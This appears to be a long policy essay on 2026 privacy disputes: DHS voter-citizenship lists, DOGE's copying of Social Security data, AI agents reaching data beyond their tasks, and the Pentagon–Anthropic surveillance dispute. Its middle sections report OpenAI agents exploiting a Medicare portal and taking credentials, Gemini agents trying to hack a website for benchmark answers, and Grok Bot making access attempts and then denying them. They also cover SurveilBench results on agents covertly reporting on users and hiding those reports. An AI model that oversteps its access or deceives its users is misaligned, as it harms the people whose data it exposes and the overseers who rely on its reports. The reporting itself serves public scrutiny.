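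The docket of the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) shows that the stay is temporary, lasting until the appeals court decides the case and the Supreme Court deals with any further petition. In *DHS Applauds Supreme Court Ruling Allowing Voter Citizenship Verification* (2026), the department's general counsel, James Percival, calls it "remarkable" that DHS needed an emergency petition to use "government data" against illegal voting. The Privacy Act, however, treats each agency as holding records for its own purposes and requires a reason before another agency can have them.

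### Lists that states had not requested

States request checks through SAVE, but during 2026 federal officials also compiled their own lists of suspected non-citizen voters and sent them to states that had not asked for them. DHS obtained full or partial voter rolls from at least 47 states and matched them against government databases, according to Reuters' *How Trump's noncitizen voter lists could affect the midterms* (2026).

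The lists of possible non-citizens shrank when they were checked. IBTimes UK's *We Will Find You* reports that DHS first flagged nearly 16,000 possible non-citizens in Nevada and later only 185 potential matches. In October the Justice Department told California that about 20,000 of its registered voters were probably non-citizens, and sued to stop the state from counting their ballots until it had checked their citizenship. Federal courts refused to order this. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, then analysed the list with a judge's permission and found that 42% of the names were not on the state's current voter roll. Some of those roughly 8,400 people may have moved away, so the figure does not measure mistakes about citizenship, but the list did include naturalised citizens.

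*The Trump administration's voter roll crusade could continue* (Joffe-Block, 2026) describes what has happened since the election on 3 November. The Justice Department has dropped its suit against California but has not withdrawn its subpoenas to several county election offices. Federal prosecutors have charged dozens of people with voting or registering illegally, so the problem is real but very rare relative to the number of voters. Democrats won control of Congress and could hold hearings on how DHS made its lists.

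Two rulings by judges in Washington are now obstacles to more lists. In October one judge vacated the Justice Department's project of collecting unredacted voter rolls, comparing them with federal databases and telling states whom to remove. The department has appealed. The night before the election, another judge found that the Justice Department and DHS have no statutory authority to distribute lists of supposed non-citizens to election officials, and that doing so violates the Privacy Act.

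The election-eve ruling can be reconciled with the Supreme Court's stay, because the 1996 law obliges DHS to respond to an inquiry, and sending a list that nobody requested does not do that. If higher courts accept this distinction, the Privacy Act will still restrict what the federal government does on its own initiative, but a state will be able to get around the restriction by asking DHS to check its whole roll.

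### Social Security data in DOGE's hands

A written agreement between two agencies gave SAVE access to the SSA's master file. Staff from DOGE, the cost-cutting office, gained access to the SSA's records through a less formal process. A district judge blocked their access to personal data while she considered whether it was lawful, but the Supreme Court lifted the block in June 2025. RSN's *Trump's Winning at the Supreme Court. Justice Jackson Warns About 'Troubling Message'* quotes Jackson's dissent, in which she objected that the majority had not required the government to show that waiting would cause it irreparable harm.

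That August, Charles Borges, the SSA's chief data officer, filed a whistleblower complaint. He alleged that DOGE staff had copied the master file, which covers more than 300 million people, to a cloud environment without independent security oversight. He did not claim that outsiders had broken in. The SSA replied that the data were in a long-established environment, walled off from the internet, and that it knew of no breach.

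In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected statements it had made to the Maryland court hearing the DOGE case. It disclosed that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that the SSA had not approved, and that the SSA could not determine what data they had shared or whether it was still on the server. One DOGE staff member had also signed an agreement with an advocacy group that wanted help analysing voter rolls to find fraud and overturn election results in some states. The filing did not establish that the group received any of the SSA's data.

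The corrections concern different events from those Borges described, so they do not prove his account. But they undermine the agency's assurances, because the government had told a court that it was controlling DOGE's access when it did not know what DOGE's staff had done. Notices and matching agreements have little effect on data that leave by an unofficial route. The SSA would have needed logs that DOGE's staff could not avoid and technical limits on copying the file.

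People whose records leave this way may never find out, which could prevent them from suing. In 2026, the full federal appeals court covering Maryland removed part of this obstacle. It held that an unauthorised disclosure of Social Security data is close enough to a traditional invasion of privacy to count as an injury, even if the person did not know about it.

### Making a purpose rule hold

The Privacy Act cannot bind a later Congress, which could pass a law opening the SSA's file to every election office. But the Act can make judges ask whether Congress really decided to do that. When Congress has wanted agencies to use Social Security numbers for checks, it has often given explicit permission, as it did for the tax authorities in 1976. It could make this practice a rule by providing that a general duty to share information does not override the Privacy Act unless the later law names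 the Act. A future Congress could still make exceptions, but it would have to make them openly, and courts would have less room to infer them from broadly worded statutes.

Emergency court orders can also come too late. The new SAVE ran for 13 months before Sooknanan vacated it, and the Supreme Court suspended her ruling 95 days later. The plaintiffs lost their first request because they could not yet show irreparable harm, and they could prove it only after Texas had cancelled people's registrations. The Privacy Act does not let courts halt a system because an agency skipped the public notice or disclosed records unlawfully, so the plaintiffs had to rely on a general law about administrative decisions. Congress could give courts that power and let them stop a new use automatically until the 30 days for comment have passed. This would have delayed SAVE at the outset, when a delay would have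 harmed the government little and the next federal election was more than a year away.

A narrower order might also have been harder to overturn. Sooknanan vacated the whole new system because nobody had properly argued for separating its parts, and the Supreme Court then objected that she had blocked inquiries about individuals. The parties could have asked her to forbid only the bulk uploads. An official with a specific reason to doubt one voter's citizenship could then have checked that person, which is much closer to what the 1996 law describes, but no state could have run its entire electorate through the SSA's outdated records at once.

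## AI agents that reached data nobody meant them to have

The Privacy Act governs agencies that decide to share somebody's records. An AI agent can reach records without anyone deciding to share them, because the person who gives it a task often doesn't know what it will open.

Most agents use a person's access. An assistant that answers someone's email signs in as that person, so it can read, send and delete whatever they can. Other agents read the screen, notifications or files on a device, so they can see the contents of apps that nobody has connected to them. A few have gained access on their own by exploiting a flaw in a website or using an access key that someone left exposed.

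All of this conflicts with least privilege, the security principle that a user or program gets only the access its current task needs. The principle is easy to apply to payroll software, which does the same job every month and never needs to see medical notes. It is harder to apply to an agent, because people want agents for jobs that nobody listed in advance. Organising a trip might take a calendar, a bank card and a scan of a passport, so users may be tempted to grant access to everything at the start. Jeong, Pham and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Snitches Get Glitches* that users frequently choose a mode that lets an agent act without asking them first.

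### A question about skin medicines

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. OpenAI gave the model research questions to answer from published statistics. One question, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria.

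Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, partly from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a Services Australia site that publishes figures from the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent found that it could run commands on the site's server by sending them through the public reporting interface, without an account or password.

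OpenAI later found that its agents had also gone further than the company intended on other Australian government sites. IT-Online reports OpenAI's account of the Medicare service and three of these other sites.

| Website | What the agents did | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Statistics Reporting Service | Ran commands on the server and wrote files to it | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics |
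| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Sent requests through a public crime map | Application settings, job records, logs and website metadata |
| Victorian Department of Health | Used an access key that they found exposed | Reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Tried to bypass access controls, without success | Aggregate statistics that appear to have been public |

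The company says its agents did not open individual medical or crime records on any of these sites. If that is true, the direct harm to patients was small. By comparison, the 2022 breach of Medibank, Australia's largest health insurer, compromised the personal and health claims data of about 9.7 million people.

The Medicare breach matters mainly because nobody had arranged the agent's access. In Sacramento and in the dispute over SAVE, officials arranged access first, and a court could later examine the arrangement. In the Medicare case, a routine question about skin medicines led the agent to run commands on a government server, and neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed at the time. A rule about who may query Medicare's files would have made no difference, because nobody had asked the agent to query them.

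### The delay before Australia knew

OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing old training runs, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the breach.

The email went to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff first saw it about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he was deeply disappointed by the company's delay. He also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

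OpenAI reported a break-in by its own model to an inbox that staff check once a day, which is a poor place for such a report. It had some reason to choose that address, since an outside researcher who noticed a flaw would have written there too.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. Even after the extra month, OpenAI's notice was inaccurate. Its email of 10 September said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its public statement at the end of the month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Stolen credentials can let an intruder back in after the owner has repaired the original flaw, so this was one of the details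 Services Australia most needed OpenAI to get right.

OpenAI concedes in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better. It has also promised money for Australia's cyber defences and a local task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately, even with partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the company is reviewing tests of its agents going back to November 2025. By the time of the hearing, it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

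OpenAI also now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended internet use. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the monitoring allowed OpenAI to warn the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than the previous 83 days, but it suggests that the new precautions caught the breach without preventing it. Anthropic told the same committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases involving Australian government sites.

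Kwon advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites. He described the Medicare breach as "not super-sophisticated", so a human attacker could probably have managed it too. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent its email.

### Muse and the Signal messages

In November 2026 Reuters reported that Muse, an AI agent from Meta, had read an employee's private messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The investigation, which The Straits Times ran under the title *Not a-Muse-d!*, draws on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta staff. Muse answers emails, books appointments and buys things for its users. People had downloaded it more than 10 million times since its launch in September.

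The employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer a Signal message from her sister, although she had not knowingly given Muse access to other apps. Signal encrypts messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt them. Muse read the message on the employee's own phone after Signal had decrypted it, so it didn't have to break the encryption.

A colleague found that Muse's default setup on Android phones included permission to read notifications, which can display the text of new messages. Reuters then worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, to test whether Muse could read Signal messages on other devices. On an Android phone, Muse read them from notifications. On a Mac, it read them using screenshots and the accessibility tools Apple provides for people with disabilities. An iPhone blocked the same request.

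Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the reported cases "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Meta also said that its employees use versions of Muse that the public does not have, according to UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*. The tests are consistent with this reply, because the testers asked Muse to read the messages. The results show what the permissions allow, but not how often Muse reads messages unasked.

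Meta's account of consent is harder to accept. Muse has a tool called Connector for linking it to particular apps, and anyone who had left Signal unlinked would reasonably assume that Muse couldn't read it. In the tests, Muse bypassed Connector and used the general permissions from its setup. El Destape's *La grave falla interna en la nueva inteligencia artificial de Meta* points out that the agent didn't break through any barrier in the tests, so the main question is how much a user's initial consent allows.

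Other employees received bank balances that were not theirs, or messages that seemed to continue a stranger's conversation. Meta says many of these were hallucinations, meaning the model made them up. Reuters could not establish whether Muse had invented the information or taken it from other people's accounts. Made-up balances expose nobody, but the employees could not tell whether the balances they received were made up or belonged to someone else.

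Even a user's careful consent doesn't cover the people who message them. The employee's sister had written to her on an encrypted service and had not agreed to anything with Meta. The Insider's *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal* reports that, in a similar case, Ireland's data protection authority got the social network X to stop training AI on data that its agent, Grok Bot, had collected about people other than the agent's users. Such data could include holiday photos that someone sends to a friend who has connected the agent.

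### What blocking screenshots leaves open

Apple responded by restricting developers' use of accessibility tools on Macs and adding permissions designed for agents. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* reports that the change appeared in a test version of macOS from 16 November and that permissions already granted stay in force. So people who set up Muse before the change may have to withdraw its access themselves.

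Signal now blocks screenshots of its app by default. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* quotes a blog post in which Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, called the remedy "incomplete" because an agent might still retrieve messages from files stored on a device. Blocking screenshots also doesn't appear to stop agents from reading notifications, which is how Muse got access on Android. Whittaker wants developers to be able to mark an app as off limits to agents, AI companies to respect the mark, and operating system makers to enforce it.

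The last part of her proposal matters most, because an app has little defence against the system it runs on. Signal warns that Apple, Google and Microsoft are building agents deep into their operating systems, where the agents can bypass individual apps' privacy protections. Udbhav Tiwari, Signal's head of strategy and global affairs, fears that governments could demand the data these agents collect instead of breaking encryption or putting spyware on phones, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, which cites a report by Politico. The three companies declined to comment.

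If Tiwari is right, agents that are convenient for each user would also create bulk access to private messages, because a few companies could reach the contents of billions of devices. For now, this is a warning about what governments might do. How serious the risk is depends partly on where an agent stores what it reads, since a company cannot hand over text that never leaves the phone. Meta says Muse runs in a virtual machine in the cloud, so at least some of what it reads probably leaves the phone.

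### Agents that report on their own users

People choose to install Muse, but an employee may have no choice about the agent on a work laptop. The employer writes its system prompt, the standing instructions that the user normally can't see or change. Jeong and colleagues studied whether such an agent would monitor its user. When they wrote in June 2026, they knew of no case outside a laboratory, but they found such an agent easy to set up. They gave Anthropic's Claude Cowork to an imaginary PhD student whose supervisor had hidden an instruction to forward summaries about "career growth opportunities". When the student asked for a to-do list, the agent found a job offer and told the supervisor about it.

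For a systematic test, the researchers wrote SurveilBench, a set of 330 fictional cases set in companies, education and police forces. Each contains five documents with evidence of some issue, five routine ones and a list of contacts. In 303 cases there is something to report, from a firm playing down battery fires to an employee looking for another job or supporting a political cause. The other 27 are harmless.

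Under their definition, an agent is surveillant if it meets two conditions when a surveillance prompt is added to its instructions. It must send information from the session to somebody outside the user's task with a probability of at least some threshold δ, and its answer to the user must differ by at most a small amount ε from the answer it would have given without the prompt. The second condition makes the surveillance hard to notice, because the user still gets the work they asked for.

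The researchers asked agents built on ten models to summarise the documents and gave them tools that included email. They ran each case three times and calculated the share of runs in which the agent sent at least one report, separating recipients inside the organisation from those outside. Another model graded the summaries. In the cases about public dangers, agents that sent emails wrote summaries that scored at most 1.8 points lower out of 100.

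Even with neutral instructions, six of the ten models sometimes reported what they found. Four did so rarely, but GLM 5.1 did so in more than 35% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in more than 90%. The researchers then had a model rewrite the system prompt to produce more correct reports and fewer false ones, which took a few rounds and less than $12. With the new prompt, nine of the ten models reported in 75% to 97% of cases, while GPT 5.4 mini stayed below 20%. The researchers had tuned the prompt only on Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on most of the others.

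In a separate test, the researchers checked whether four models would conceal their reports. When a user asked whether the agent had contacted anyone, all four answered truthfully every time. After the researchers added an instruction to reply with a bland line about organisational policy, the agents admitted to fewer than 10% of their reports.

The range of 75% to 97% includes some reports that most people would welcome, such as telling a regulator about dangerous batteries. In runs that involved only private matters, such as job hunting, politics and religion, agents built on five of the models and given the tuned prompt emailed somebody inside the organisation 46% to 84% of the time. Those rates are lower than the same agents' overall rates, but still high enough to help an employer find out who plans to leave.

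A simulated workplace also makes the agent's job easier. Nearly half of the files in each case concern the issue, whereas a real employee might have one revealing email among thousands of files. A language model wrote all the documents, and the cases contain no images or audio.

SurveilBench gives good evidence that agents will follow an instruction to spy, but its most important gap is that it has too few harmless cases to measure false alarms reliably. Most models reported none of the 27 harmless cases, but an agent that wrongly reports 10% of harmless people would still have about a 6% chance of doing the same. Suppose such an agent works in a company of 10,000 where 100 people are organising a union, and it finds 90 of them. It would send 90 correct reports and 990 false ones, so only one in twelve would be right.

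Some agents reported the surveillance itself. In the cases about private matters, Gemini 3.1 Pro emailed government bodies about the employer's monitoring in 36% of runs, sometimes at addresses that were not in its contact list. This complicates the staffing argument, because the agent did what a reluctant official might have done. But it is not a reliable safeguard, because the same model reported the employee to government bodies in 61% of runs, and the tuned prompt cut its outside emails about private matters to almost nothing.

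### Which remedy fits which failure

Only some of these cases involve an agent going rogue, though news reports tend to describe them all that way. A remedy for one kind of failure can be useless against another.

| Failure | Example | Remedies that fit |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer misuses the agent | An employer's hidden instruction to report on staff | Liability for deployers, notice to users, independent logs |
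| Someone grants permissions carelessly | Muse reading Signal messages | Consent for each app, separate credentials for the agent, limits in the operating system |
| The agent exceeds its instructions | The Medicare portal | Containment and live monitoring, incident reporting, liability for developers |

An agent that spies on an employee for an employer is doing what it was told, so a more obedient model would make the problem worse. Least privilege doesn't help either, because the employer decides which privileges the agent gets. The supplier's usage policy might forbid such spying, but the supplier can't enforce the policy unless it finds out. Jeong and colleagues want legislation that holds deployers accountable if they give an agent broad access to people's data and let it use that access outside the user's task or reasonable expectations. This would apply the principle of purpose limitation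 to agents. New York already requires employers to give notice of electronic monitoring, but notice helps little if the employee can't turn the agent off. The researchers also suggest that independent services monitor what agents do, since few employees have the time or expertise to check every file access and outgoing message.

The most direct remedy for careless permissions is to stop giving agents access to a person's whole account. An agent with its own credentials could be limited to reading one calendar for one hour, and the calendar's log would show that the agent, not the user, had opened it. This is safer than relying on instructions, as a case involving Grok Bot illustrates. NewCore, which sells security for AI agents and so has an interest in the subject, found that two of the bots had made 31 attempts in five days to reach apps on its employees' accounts. One employee had told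 the bot four times not to act on its own. None of the attempts reached any data, but the bot denied making them and its history contained no record of them. Logs should therefore be kept outside the agent. Grok Bot's maker has since added a setting that lets administrators turn off the bot's unprompted messages, which are on by default.

Google objects that Android users already have to grant notification access deliberately, although it is considering further controls. More prompts could also train people to press "allow" without reading. On the iPhone, the operating system refused the request whatever the user had agreed to during setup, which suggests a way to avoid this problem. An operating system could block access to messaging, banking and health apps by default and ask for consent only when someone tries to connect one of them.

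Separate credentials would not have protected Medicare, because the agent had no credentials for the portal. OpenAI could have limited what the agent was able to send to the internet, but searching government websites requires a fairly open connection, and the attack went through an interface meant for the public. Monitoring and prompt notice therefore matter more. Australia's government is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and Kwon said OpenAI would welcome the requirement because it would set "clear expectations". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, believes that for each incident companies disclose, many more never become public. The Medicare case suggests that a reporting rule should set both a deadline and a recipient, since the voluntary notice took 29 days and then sat in a general inbox. Early notices will contain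 mistakes, but the Medicare notice also contained mistakes despite the delay.

An agent's instructions can also encourage it to seek data it was not meant to have. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, an AI testing company, gave agents built on Google's Gemini 4 Argon an impossible task, often with orders to "NEVER stop, NEVER give up". In some runs the agents had internet access, and they tried to hack the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for benchmark answers that did not exist. Both organisations say the agents reached no private data. Nobody told the agents to attack a website, but the testers are partly to blame for the attempt, along with the model.

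Liability is harder to assign when one company builds an AI system and another uses it. Schneier compares an AI company to the owner of a dog that bites someone, who cannot escape blame by saying that the dog went rogue. The comparison fits the Medicare breach well, because OpenAI built the agent, chose its task and ran it. It fits less well when an employer uses another company's model on its staff, because the employer controls how it is used. Meta's terms of service make users responsible for what Muse does. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued against industry-wide safety standards on the grounds that companies already want to earn trust and avoid legal risk, but Meta has less reason to avoid that risk if its terms succeed in passing it to users.

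California is one of a dozen American states suing OpenAI over its alleged lack of safety measures. Its complaint of 17 November cites the attack on Hugging Face and seeks civil penalties. The state's justice department accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing models with strong hacking abilities without proper oversight and of misleading consumers. Civil penalties suit this kind of incident better than compensation does, because a breach like the one at Medicare may cause patients no loss they could claim for.

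## The Pentagon, Anthropic and limits set by contract

AI companies set usage policies, which are contract terms that forbid customers from using their models in certain ways. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, moved to remove Anthropic's models from its systems because the company would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. The dispute tests whether a supplier can limit surveillance that the law allows.

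### From a $200 million contract to an ultimatum

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always contained the two prohibitions. The Pentagon did not treat them as a security problem at the time, and one of its agencies gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

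That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, which extended the disagreement beyond GenAI.mil.

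Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* identifies commercially available information as a sticking point. This is personal data, such as location or browsing histories, that anyone, including a government, can buy from data brokers. Anthropic wanted the contract to explicitly bar the Pentagon from collecting such information on Americans in bulk, and the Pentagon refused.

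On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders and called their concerns "understandable", but gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

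The talks continued even after Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, sent Anthropic new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here".

### Who should decide what the law leaves open

The day before the deadline, Anthropic's chief executive published the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that mass surveillance is legal only where the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a profile of anyone. If the law permits every step, a promise to obey it does not rule out mass surveillance. Anthropic also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the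 user intended.

This is a good argument that the law has a gap, but not that a supplier should fill it. Anthropic chose its own exceptions and could change them, just as it dropped most of its other restrictions during the talks. Its surveillance exception also protects only Americans, and Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

The Pentagon held that existing law was enough. Michael said the department always complies with the Constitution's protections for Americans' civil liberties and does not engage in unlawful domestic surveillance. In Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, agrees that the department already has adequate policies and attributes the dispute mostly to "personalities and politics".

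The Pentagon also had a democratic argument. Voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance powers, but they have no say over a company's usage policy. If each supplier wrote its own exceptions, the military's rules would depend on which model each tool used. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier who can withhold or restrict critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

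This fear had some basis. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Michael also says Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to wait for a supplier's answer during an attack.

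But that argument is much stronger for weapons than for surveillance. An analysis of purchased records on millions of Americans can usually wait a day while lawyers discuss it. If the Pentagon had no plans to run one, it would have lost little by promising not to. Its best answer is that somebody has to interpret any promise, and "mass surveillance" is vague enough for a supplier to object to a legitimate operation. This is a reasonable objection to a vague clause, but a weaker objection to a clause specifically about bulk data from brokers.

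### The wording that OpenAI accepted

OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" and published the clauses it considered relevant. The first version, in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" but did not mention public or purchased information. The Intercept (2026) reports that OpenAI negotiated stricter terms after widespread criticism, and the company announced them on 2 March.

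Under the new wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Another sentence states that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

The mention of purchased data is an improvement, but it makes the Pentagon's position harder to understand, because the Pentagon had refused Anthropic's request for a limit on the same kind of data. The two limits do differ, since Anthropic wanted to rule out bulk collection and OpenAI's clause covers only deliberate surveillance. Still, the concession lends some support to Horowitz's view that the dispute was partly personal.

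The word "intentionally" leaves the largest gap. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* raises the problem of incidental collection, in which a search for one person also picks up data on others. Suppose an analyst gives a model purchased location data and asks for every phone that spent time near a foreign embassy last month. The analyst is looking for spies, but most of the phones belong to Americans who work nearby, so the model traces the movements of thousands of Americans nobody intended to track. The published clauses do not specify whether the analyst must delete those results or may search them later for another reason.

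The references to existing law are also ambiguous. The main prohibition begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", which could be just another promise to obey the law. It could also mean that the clause prohibits only surveillance that is already illegal, in which case it adds very little. The sentence about purchased data is evidence against that narrow reading, but it is worded as a clarification of the prohibition, not an extension of it.

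OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance laws as they exist today, so its limits will survive if the government later changes those laws. That would help if Congress weakened the laws, but it does not close the gap Amodei described, which already exists. The published clauses also name the statutes without excluding later amendments.

OpenAI's staff made stronger claims than the contract's wording supports. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security partnerships, as saying the Pentagon "has no legal authority" to analyse bulk data on Americans from brokers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more cautious, answering "Yes, I am" when asked whether he worried about a later dispute with the Pentagon over what is legal.

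A simpler limit may prove more useful than either sentence. OpenAI reports that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use its services without a new agreement. Checking which agency is using a system is much easier than checking an analyst's intentions. However, the company says the Pentagon "affirmed" this limit, and the published clauses do not include it.

### Two courts and two statutes

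The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. She also found a Fifth Amendment violation, because the government gave Anthropic no chance to respond before imposing the penalties.

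Lin relied largely on the government's conduct. In his four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security. Afterwards the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic, and other officials discussed using its new Mythos model. Lin thought that none of this was consistent with a real fear of sabotage. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could punish Anthropic for disagreeing in public.

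On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". The majority rejected the retaliation claim because it thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

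The difference between the two statutes explains much of the conflict. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority interpreted "manipulate" to cover training a model to refuse certain tasks, whatever the supplier's motive.

| | California ruling | D.C. Circuit ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
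| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct the statute covers | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Do restrictions imposed in good faith count? | No | Yes |
| Outcome | Designation and wider ban unlawful | Designation upheld |

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the Washington ruling. She wrote that a contractor must now agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". In her view, Congress wanted to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not penalise an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

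Henderson's reading makes better sense of the list as a whole, although the majority is right that "any person" is plainly broader than "an adversary". Courts often interpret a general word by the words around it, and "manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data. Every supplier decides what its product will and won't do. If that counts as manipulation, the law covers almost any supplier whose product lacks a function the Pentagon wants.

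The courts also emphasised different facts. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model first. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate an installed model. The Washington majority relied on Anthropic's control over training, possible updates and past refusals. Testing before installation should catch many refusals, though it could miss one that occurs only in unusual situations.

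For now, the California ruling blocks the wider ban, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the Washington court to reconsider. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

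### Who would notice a breach

Anthropic's prohibition on mass surveillance depended on the Pentagon's willingness to obey it, because the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. The military version of Claude gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores either, so if an analyst had used Claude to monitor Americans, the company would probably not have found out.

Under its arrangement with the Pentagon, OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, screens their use with its own classifiers (programs that detect prohibited requests) and has staff with security clearances working alongside the government. OpenAI says these measures let it verify independently that the Pentagon respects its limits. If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI could notice a pattern of forbidden requests that Anthropic would have missed.

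Classifiers have the same base-rate problem as the surveillance systems they are supposed to prevent. Suppose military staff send a million requests a day, and 100 of these serve domestic surveillance. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest would produce 90 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Reviewers could check that many, but to tell the correct alarms from the false ones, they would need to know why each analyst made the request.

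Even a confirmed breach might have few consequences. An employee who discovered one on a classified network could not lawfully disclose it publicly. The Americans whose records the Pentagon had searched would not know about it, and they are not parties to the contract. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement, but it would lose a major customer, and Anthropic's experience suggests that the Pentagon might retaliate.

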